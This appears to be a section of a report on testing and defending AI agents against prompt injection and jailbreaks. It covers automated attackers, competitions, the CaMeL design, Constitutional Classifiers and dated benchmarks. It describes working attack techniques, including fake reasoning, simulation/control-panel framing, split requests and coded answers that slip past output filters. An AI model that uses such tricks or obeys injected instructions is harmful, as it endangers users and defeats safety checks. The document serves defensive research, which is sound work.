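### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested it on several kinds of attack that it had kept out of training.

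| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks and tasks | The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, some whole datasets, and all coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89%, depending on the test |
| Held-out red-teaming exercise | Fresh attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Fake reasoning in chat | New examples of the technique | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
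| Replay of people's attacks from 2025 | The attacks | None succeeded |

The first row is the best evidence that the training carried over to something unfamiliar, particularly because it includes an area of work that GPT-5.6 had not practiced defending. It also shows the weakest results, since nearly half of the attacks may still have worked on the hardest of these tests. However, Wallace and colleagues say that grading errors and ambiguous tasks sometimes keep any model from a perfect score.

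The figure of under 4% may look much better partly because the attacker was GPT-Red, whose attacks had helped train GPT-5.6. An attacker with different methods might be more successful, as Gray Swan's newer automated attacker was against Fable 5.1. However, the exercise left out the extra safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, which made GPT-Red's task easier in that respect than a real attacker's.

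### Routes that GPT-Red could not choose

A developer that relied on GPT-Red alone would very thoroughly search only the attack routes someone had already thought of. For example, GPT-Red could try thousands of ways to get from an incoming email to an outgoing one in the email assistant's table of inputs and powers, but it would not detect that the table lacks a row for attachments.

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code is a harder case. GPT-Red can edit some local files in coding tasks, so it could conceivably have planted one that a program loads by mistake. But the published examples all work by misleading the model. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks, which OpenAI plans to expand.

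Threat modeling can make up for part of this. A team could take a neglected pair from its table, such as code output that leads to running more code, build a few tasks around it and let an automated attacker practice on them. People would choose the route and leave the attacker to search for techniques that work on it, since that search is tedious for people and easy to automate.

### Seven thousand attacks and a weaker defense

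An automated attacker can also waste most of its effort on one trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith looked far better, breaking 69% of the tasks and collecting 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method hijacked 19 of 40 tasks when used against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and 11 when used against the other copy.

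Attack programs tend to repeat themselves because they earn a reward for every success. A program that learns to tell the agent that the user's task is already finished, for example, can use that trick on one task after another. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the program satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that a buyer who hears that an agent faced thousands of successful attacks can fairly ask how many were really the same one.

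PIPETTE, the system that He and colleagues built in response, gives the attacker an extra reward for new techniques. A language model first describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system boils these descriptions down to a list of 32 basic tricks. When a new attack comes in, another language model scores how fully the most relevant tricks on the list explain it, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The extra reward is:

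novelty reward = *s* × (1 − *E*)

Here *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* measures how fully known tricks explain it. A working attack with an *E* of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, while one with an *E* of 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker can't get a reward for strange nonsense. The system rebuilds the list of known tricks every 25 training steps and keeps the old material, which stops the attacker from being rewarded again for an earlier trick.

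He and colleagues ran the comparison on two models, with two ways of retraining each. In the first, the model learns from rewards for its own behavior, and in the second it learns to copy recorded examples of correct behavior. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 40, that the best of the three unseen methods hijacked.

| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
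|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was the larger one for both models, and it produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons. But only the first gap is big, and the others are just one or two tasks. Even the first could be luck, because a gap of eight or more tasks would occur a little under one time in ten if the two copies were equally easy to hijack and their results were independent. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the counts are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

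The case for rewarding new techniques is stronger, since PIPETTE's attacks gave the best defense in all four rows. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied. It isn't certain that variety made the difference, because the programs also sampled attacks differently, and nobody has checked the novelty scores against human judgment. He et al. say they haven't shown that repetition is the only cause.

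PIPETTE also defines novelty only in terms of techniques. Its attacker can write only the text inserted at a fixed place in the task, so no reward could lead it to attack by a different route.

### What competitions add and what they cost

Competitions bring in people with different habits, and one in 2025 did so cheaply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and that about 3% of their attempts, or 8,648, succeeded. That is less than $5 in prize money per successful attack. The figure excludes the cost of building 41 scenarios and running the models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

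The attacks that beat the strongest model were the most useful. The organizers later replayed a selection of successful attacks, and the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI also notes this pattern. A developer can therefore learn a lot from attacks on models stronger than its own, but little from attacks on weaker ones.

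Much of a crowd's value may come from a few people. The most reusable attack was to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Versions of it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 versions came from one contestant. One use of a large open competition is to find such people, who may not have an obvious background for the job. For example, the best performer on Gray Swan's original competition site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

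Crowds also reuse known methods. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, but the next two were old methods of persuasion: telling the agent to stop thinking critically, and promising rewards or threatening punishment. Several models also began to fail more often partway through, possibly because contestants had found a template that worked and were reusing it. We therefore can't tell from the number of successful attacks how many techniques remain undiscovered.

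Prizes can further discourage the search for new kinds of attack. If a competition pays for each success, someone with a working template will usually earn more by trying it on the next scenario than by looking for a new idea. Organizers could copy PIPETTE and pay extra for a technique that nobody else has submitted, though they would need judges to decide what counts as new. The 2025 organizers corrected for a different bias by hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each contestant, so that people wouldn't all attack the same famous model.

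Gray Swan began a bigger competition in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios each week until early November. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company also has to build realistic simulated environments and attack them itself to make sure an agent can't escape and do real damage.

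All of that prize money was for indirect prompt injection, so a contestant who noticed another kind of flaw, perhaps one in which the model never reads a malicious instruction, would have had little reason to pursue it in the contest.

Competitions do give defenders a head start on the attacks that turn up in them. After the 2025 event, each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the American and British government institutes received all the attacks. The organizers published only 95, all of which had succeeded against Qwen but failed against every closed model.

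### A flaw that expert review missed

The best evidence that automated search can find what experts overlooked comes from cryptography. HAWK was a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

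Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but had left open whether anyone could. Of the two copies of the model that investigated this, one dismissed the idea as infeasible and the other made it work. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure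 as its designers had intended, which would have removed much of its appeal. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so in this case the red team found the attack before real attackers could use it.

In its search for a flaw in HAWK, Mythos Preview had a freedom that GPT-Red lacks. It was given a target and a goal, but nobody told it which part of the design to attack. It also had an advantage that is rare in AI security, since anyone can run an attack on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, took much longer to check because the attack is too slow to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

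A red team could give an attacker of this kind a complete test copy of the email assistant and one forbidden outcome to bring about, such as private mail reaching an address that the user didn't choose. The attacker could use anything an outsider can reach, including attachments and web pages, and the team would check the mail log to see whether it had succeeded. An attack like Rehberger's would count as a success even though nobody had listed its route in advance. The search might cost as much as the one on HAWK and find nothing. A well-funded real attacker could also pay for the same search.

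## Can a defense work without recognizing the attack?

A defense doesn't have to recognize an attack if it limits what the attack can achieve. If an email assistant can send mail only to the company's own staff, a stranger can't use it to obtain invoices, however cleverly they word the request. Such defenses can stop techniques nobody has invented yet. But most make the system less useful, and they don't stop an attacker who can do harm through actions the system allows.

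### A class of flaw that mostly disappeared

Software developers can already block attacks on one class of flaw without recognizing them. Programs written in C or C++ can write data outside the memory set aside for it, so an overlong username can let an attacker run code. Rust, a *memory-safe* language, prevents such writes in most code, whatever the username contains. Its compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the program checks for others as it runs.

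Google writes much of its new Android code in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, compared with 76% in 2019.

Google's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. Its roughly five million lines of Rust have had one, which Google fixed before release. A rate based on a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer code. But even if four more turned up, Rust's rate would still be a thousand times lower.

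That one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, in which the programmer takes over some of the checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is written this way. A second defense, which surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones, would have turned an attack into a crash. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaws, such as a missing permission check, and these other kinds now make up more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities.

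### A plan that an email can't change

Language models have no equivalent of Rust, because instructions and data reach them as one stream of text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that some risk of confusing the two remains as long as they share a context. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data apart by dividing the work between two language models and an ordinary program, much as Simon Willison had suggested in 2023.

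Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to find a supplier's latest email and send the invoice total to Dana in accounting. The email contains the invoice and a hidden instruction to forward all of this month's invoices to an outside address. CaMeL's planning model sees the employee's request but not the email, and writes a program along these lines:

```
email = latest_email(sender="supplier")
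total = extract(email, "invoice total")
send_email(to="dana", body=total)
```

The rest goes roughly like this:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the email. It attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may see it.
2. A second language model reads the email to find the total. The hidden instruction may well fool this model, but it has no tools, so it can only return a wrong answer. The answer inherits the email's labels.
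3. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. Dana's address came from the employee, and Dana may see the total, so the message goes out.

The other invoices stay in the mailbox because no line of the program forwards them, and nothing in the email can add a line.

The labels matter most when a request depends on a detail in the email. The employee might ask the assistant to send a contract to the address in the supplier's email. The plan is still fixed, but if an attacker wrote the email, the attacker chooses the recipient. Since the label shows that the address came from outside, the interpreter can block the message or ask the employee first.

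Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This drop is much smaller than the one the PIGuard filter caused in AutoDojo's test, although the tests used different models.

"Provable" has a narrow meaning here. The interpreter guarantees that every action obeys the policy, but someone still has to write a good policy. The interpreter also doesn't guarantee that the total is right, so the supplier's email could make the assistant send Dana a false figure.

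### When the plan doesn't fit the job

The biggest practical problem with a fixed plan is that things go wrong while an agent works. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that even harmless errors, such as a missing software component, can break the plan. Some requests also can't be planned in advance. If an employee asks the assistant to deal with the latest complaint, the assistant has to read the complaint before it can plan the steps.

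*Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that keeping untrusted text in a separate context also makes it harder for an agent to combine information from several sources. A ban on using untrusted information would be useless because a summary of a web page depends on the page, as *APEX* (2026) observes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a compromise that lets the agent process such data freely and blocks only the most dangerous outlets. This allows more tasks but protects less, since an attacker can use any outlet that the developer didn't think to block.

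Researchers have also tried to simplify these designs. CaMeL relies on a language model to write a correct program, which a small model may not be able to do. *CapLite* (2026) presents a defense for agents built on small models. Like CaMeL, it plans first and protects the details of each tool call, such as the recipient, but it doesn't need the model to write a program or policy.

Defining a leak is also difficult. The classical approach divides information into secret and public, but if the employee asks the assistant to tell a supplier whether Tuesday is free, the supplier has to learn something private. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore compares what an attacker can learn with and without an injection. In the Tuesday example, an injection would be a breach if it let the supplier learn more than they could have learned from the same task by sending ordinary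 messages.

### Simpler rules for agents

Developers who can't rebuild an agent around a planner can still limit its powers. The oldest rule is *least privilege*, which means giving each part of a system only the access its job needs. An assistant that summarizes mail, for example, doesn't need permission to delete it.

Meta presents its Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege. The rule keeps an unsupervised agent from combining outsiders' text, private data and the power to send or change things. Meta applies it to a spam email that tells an assistant to collect private messages and forward them. There are three ways to break the attack:

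- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the instruction never reaches the model.
- The assistant has no access to private data, for example because it runs in a test environment, so there is nothing worth stealing.
- The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft.

For the company's assistant, only the third option is practical, because an assistant that can't read strangers' mail or the employee's own mailbox isn't much use. Designers of other agents have more options. Meta suggests that an agent could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then gain that access after permanently losing the ability to communicate externally.

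An agent can satisfy the rule and still do damage. If it reads web pages and can edit a company's public website, a hostile page could make it deface the site, even though it has no private data to leak. The rule mainly protects against data theft.

A developer can also require a person to confirm any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. This works only if the person checks each request, and Meta warns that users may confirm blindly. If the assistant asks for approval 50 times each working day and one real attack arrives per year, the employee sees about 12,500 harmless requests for every harmful one. Axelsson's evidence suggests that people stop trusting an alarm at a much lower ratio of false alarms to real ones.

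Labels like CaMeL's can reduce the number of approval requests. The assistant could ask the employee only when text from an outsider has determined the recipient. It could also show the full address and every attachment, since the employee can't properly answer "Send this reply?" without seeing what has changed.

### Judging the answer instead of the trick

Limiting an agent's powers doesn't help much against jailbreaks, because the harm is usually in the answer itself. But a developer can filter the answers. If a model starts writing readable instructions for a chemical weapon, the filter can stop it without knowing whether the user used role-play or Morse code.

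Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced filters of this kind, trained on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what is and isn't allowed. One filter reads the request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it.

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none got it to answer all ten forbidden questions, according to the news site NeuronFeed. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. In tests, an updated version cut the success rate of artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%, the security company NeuralTrust reports. It raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points but required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic then offered rewards for breaking the system, and someone found one *universal* jailbreak, a method that works on many different questions.

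The filters' success still depended on which trick the attacker used. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around them. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking text and had the model put it back together. Others had the model answer in a kind of code, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a filter that checks only the answer detects nothing wrong.

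Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly without them, but only 49% with one trick and 32% with another. The large difference between the two suggests that attackers could find tricks that hurt accuracy less.

Anthropic's solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. Later versions save money by sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got detailed answers to at least six of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, and an answer counts as detailed if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

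| System | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks | Per million queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If it were no better than the first system, and the queries were independent, a result this good would still occur about one time in seven. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards changed over time.

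Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the reward program found one for the two-filter system either, but experts outside the program later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The result for the final system is therefore better evidence about attackers with limited time than about well-funded ones.

On a service with 100 million requests a day, the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 50,000 refusals daily. Some of those would be correct. Mistaken refusals also do less harm than the false alarms that overwhelm security analysts, because nobody has to investigate them and the user can rephrase the question. The final system adds only about 3.5% as much computation as the first system did, because a probe that needs little computation reads everything and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

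These filters can only enforce what someone has written into the constitution. The tested version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so an answer about some other harm would get through even if the user didn't disguise the request. A filter that judges each exchange on its own would also have trouble with a task that an attacker splits into harmless pieces, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1.

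### Proving that a program can't crash

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Unlike a test, which can try only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with the company Theorem.

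The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed many generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains how each test became a proof. The system compiles the test together with the library and combines the result with a mathematical description of the processor and operating system. From these it automatically generates a statement that the test never crashes. Claude writes a proof of that statement, and a proof checker called Rocq verifies it.

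Claude completed no-crash proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proofs took a few weeks and cover every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work also revealed hundreds of bugs. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzz test would be unlikely to try.

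No attack within those limits can crash one of these test programs, even if it uses a technique nobody has thought of. But each proof covers just one way of using a library, and *Pre-QED* shows that a proof can hold while the library still has bugs. For example, a proof might cover a program that opens an image but not one that resizes it. A program can also leak a password without crashing.

The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, which is much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, helps close that gap with a proof for a complete Linux program on x86. The security company Zellic believes it is the first such proof published.

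Proofs are getting easier to produce, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck is now the specification, which states what to prove, and the model of the system. Mistakes can also occur in parts that the proof assumes are correct. Symbolic Software (2026) criticized the marketing of libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library that had produced wrong outputs because of a bug in an internal component. A week later, Bhargavan (2026), who works at libcrux's developer, Cryspen, argued in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should document precisely what they have verified and what they have assumed.

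Developers can't yet prove that a language model will never follow a stranger's instructions, partly because nobody can precisely define what counts as doing so for every possible text. Verifying the interpreter in a design like CaMeL is more realistic, because the interpreter is ordinary software with explicit rules.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

Rehberger's attack on Claude Code is a hard test for all these agent designs. In the email version, the attacker plants a file in an archive of spreadsheets. A planner that never sees the email would still write a sensible plan to unpack the archive, run a script and report the sum. The script would then load the planted file without any text having changed the plan, and a monitor that checks tool calls would see only the approved call to run a script.

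*APEX* explicitly limits its guarantee to actions that go through the agent's registered tools, and it places effects that bypass those tools outside its threat model. A developer could close this gap by running every script in a sandbox with no access to the mailbox or the internet. The sandbox would work without recognizing the planted file, but the developer would first have to realize that an approved program might become malicious.

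Even with a complete threat model, an attacker can do harm through permitted actions. If a company lets its AI assistant pay invoices, a fake invoice for a plausible amount might pass every check, just as it might fool an employee. The company could limit the size of automatic payments and hold any payment to a new account for a day. This would reduce losses from fake invoices but delay some legitimate payments.

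## How should a test be designed so that its result holds for future attacks?

A test gives the best evidence about future attacks when the defense faces attacks that nobody could have used to build it, including some written specifically to beat it. Even then, the result covers only the routes that the testers tried. For the company email assistant, the procedure could go like this:

1. Write down the claim to test, including who the attacker is, what the attacker can change, and what counts as a failure.
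2. Freeze the assistant and its filters on a certain date, and test them on attacks that first appeared later.
3. Train a version of the filter without one attack technique and test it on that technique. Then do the same with a whole class of attack.
4. Keep some test items private, and replace them regularly.
5. Let attackers adapt to the defense within a fixed budget, and publish the budget with the result.
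6. Count the harmless requests that the assistant refuses.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

A testable claim about prompt injection would be that a stranger who can only send email and gets 200 attempts per scenario can obtain private mail in at most 5% of scenarios. "The assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. The company should settle the wording before it sees any results. Otherwise it could report the attack success rate per attempt or per scenario, whichever looks better.

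The claim should also specify the model's settings. Language models usually pick each token at random from the most likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Lin and colleagues calculate that, with ten candidates per token, a 20-token answer could come out in 10²⁰ ways. They found that seemingly minor changes to how a model picks its tokens can greatly change how vulnerable it is. A tester who checks one answer per prompt, under settings that the product doesn't use, may therefore miss many vulnerabilities.

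### Attacks newer than the defense

Malware researchers have measured how much higher a detector scores when testers ignore dates. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

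| Training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all dates mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The last row is the only one that matches real use, and it has the lowest scores. Malware comes in families of close variants. A random split puts at least one member of nearly every family into the training data, which helps the detector recognize the others. In real use, new families keep appearing, and the detector has not trained on any of their variants.

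The middle row is closest to how most AI security suites work, since they replay attacks older than the model. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 on a prompt injection benchmark dated to the first quarter of that year. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that good results on past malware can be misleading, because a detector that has seen one variant of an old family will probably spot the rest.

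The harmless examples in a test should also come from the same period as the malicious ones. If the malicious apps in a dataset are older than the harmless ones, a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for instance by whether they use recent Android functions. The same could easily happen with prompts. A popular jailbreak from 2023 included a statement that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in 2021, which few harmless prompts from 2026 would include.

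A test with an unrealistically high share of attacks can hide a detector's failure on future attacks. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even though they were trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, but flagging every app would have scored 0.95.

### Does a dated test exist for AI?

AV-Comparatives froze antivirus products in a similar way. An extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), recommends dated tests for any area of security where the data change over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built such a test for jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

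Weekly retraining cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. Each week, the detector labeled the new prompts itself and was then trained on those labels as if they were correct. This works only if attacks change gradually, and Piet and colleagues say that it fails on completely novel ones.

A rise to 5.5% is mild compared with what happened to the Android detectors, although the two studies use different measures. One reason may be that chatbot users in 2023 mostly copied jailbreaks from each other. The dates are also partly simulated, because for one of the two jailbreak sources, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew each day's examples in proportion to their votes. All the jailbreaks are single messages written by people, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. So a dated test for AI exists, but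 it covers chatbots from 2023 and not agents.

A current version would need the date each attack first appeared, which may be long before someone added it to a dataset. It would also need harmless requests from the same months. The hardest part is freezing everything, because a language model learns from web text that may describe the attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic, and its system card is dated September 1. An attack published in May could be in its training data, and only about two months of attacks had appeared between the cutoff and the release. A developer could publish a first result when it releases a model, then update the result three and six months later using an unchanged copy of the model.

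Someone also has to find the new attacks, and Piet and colleagues suggest a method that needs no examples of them. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the rest of a user's prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the retrained detector missed 0.2%, when each flagged 1% of harmless prompts. But the method was better at catching the attacks that matter most for a dated test, those of kinds absent from the training data, such as GCG's optimized strings.

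### Leaving out a technique, then a class

New attacks are often variants of old ones, so a test that splits attacks by date may contain little that is unfamiliar. The tester can control what is new by leaving chosen attacks out of training. For the email assistant, the company could remove every encoded instruction from the filter's training data, retrain the filter, and see how many encoded instructions it catches. It could then do the same with a whole class of attacks, such as instructions in attached images.

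The left-out attacks should also come from a different source. Fomin points out that the developers of TaskTracker, an earlier detector, left some types of attack out of training but took the training and test examples from the same datasets. A detector can still do well on such a test by recognizing the dataset. Biswas describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that also removes duplicates across datasets and sets one alarm threshold in advance instead of choosing the best one for each test.

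A control helps explain a good result. *Beyond AUROC* sends jailbreak detectors 850 harmful requests, each with and without an optimized string attached. If a detector flags both versions equally often, it is probably reacting to the request and may not detect the technique at all.

Retraining a small filter 25 times is practical, but retraining a leading language model even once is very expensive. A developer can instead leave one area out of the safety training from the start, as OpenAI did with coding tasks when it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. For a filter, the released product should still be trained on every attack class. The score from a version trained without one class will then understate how well the product handles that class, but it better indicates how the product would handle the next unknown class.

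Leaving out one known class of attack at a time gives only a rough guide to results on future attacks. A company might manage only four such tests, and four classes chosen from known ones are not a random sample of future ones. The worst of the four results probably deserves more attention than the average.

### Private items that change

MLCommons' general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split into a public practice set and a private official set, as Maple and colleagues describe. Developers can use the practice set to check that their system runs properly. The official set is harder to train on because it is private. However, testing a model on its developer's servers gives the developer a copy of every prompt used, so testers have to replace the private prompts over time.

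Items also stop being useful when every model passes. TechFeed reports that an earlier prompt injection benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, was retired because Claude models had nearly saturated it. Its replacement had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios when Anthropic tested Opus 5. By September, the version reported in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, but because the sets of attacks differed, the gap may not reflect the models at all. Testers can measure how much harder the new set is by running a few unchanged models on both sets.

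### A budget and a curve

An adaptive attacker's failure after ten tries is much weaker evidence of safety than failure after ten thousand. A test's description should therefore state the attacker's budget, including the number of attempts, the time spent, what the attacker knows about the defense, and what feedback each attempt gives. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and stated what the success rate was a percentage of. The description of that test should also say that the attacker combined techniques already known to work.

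Lin and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a search for jailbreaks. The search may find a harmful answer, which shows that the model can be jailbroken. It may check everything within its limits and find nothing, a result that applies only within those limits. Or it may run out of time, which makes the result provisional. Reporting only "no jailbreak found" would hide the difference between the last two.

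Attackers who fail can usually try again, so testers should plot success against the number of attempts. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts for several models. The table shows the rates after 1 and 15 attempts. Its final column shows what the 15-attempt rate would be if each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability.

| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
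|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Testers can't calculate an attacker's success rate over many attempts from the rate for one attempt. Measured rates are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, and the gap grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate with 100 would have been about 99%.

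A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The success rate is then 5% with one attempt, 33% with ten and 50% with 100, after which more attempts hardly help. When the curve levels off like this, persistence is probably no longer enough and the attacker needs a new idea. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the tester has stopped too early to know how high the success rate could go.

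An average attack success rate can hide how the successes are distributed across scenarios. Against Opus 5, an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use, where the model operates a screen. The coding successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while all the computer-use successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one of 14 scenarios.

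A test should measure how the attack success rate changes with repeated attempts, separately for each route an attacker could use. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A company that had tested only the coding environment would have missed this weakness.

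### Harmless requests

Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Every security score should therefore come with a count of the harmless requests the system refused at the same settings. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Someone who saw only the first result would overrate the improvement.

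The harmless requests should include ordinary work from the test period and some deliberately difficult cases. Biswas used NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. For the email assistant, a difficult case might be a request to summarize a security newsletter that quotes a real attack. The company should report results for the two kinds separately, because ordinary work is far more common and determines how often employees are refused.

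### What 300 failed attacks can establish

Suppose the company draws 300 attacks at random from a large pool, and all of them fail. By the 3/*n* rule, which applies when none of *n* attacks succeeds, the company can be 95% confident that attacks from that pool succeed less than about 1% of the time. One success would raise this limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

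If the 300 attempts were ten tries in each of 30 scenarios, they would not be independent, and a safer limit would be that attackers succeed within ten tries in at most about 10% of scenarios. To lower that limit to 5%, testers would need 59 scenarios without a success.

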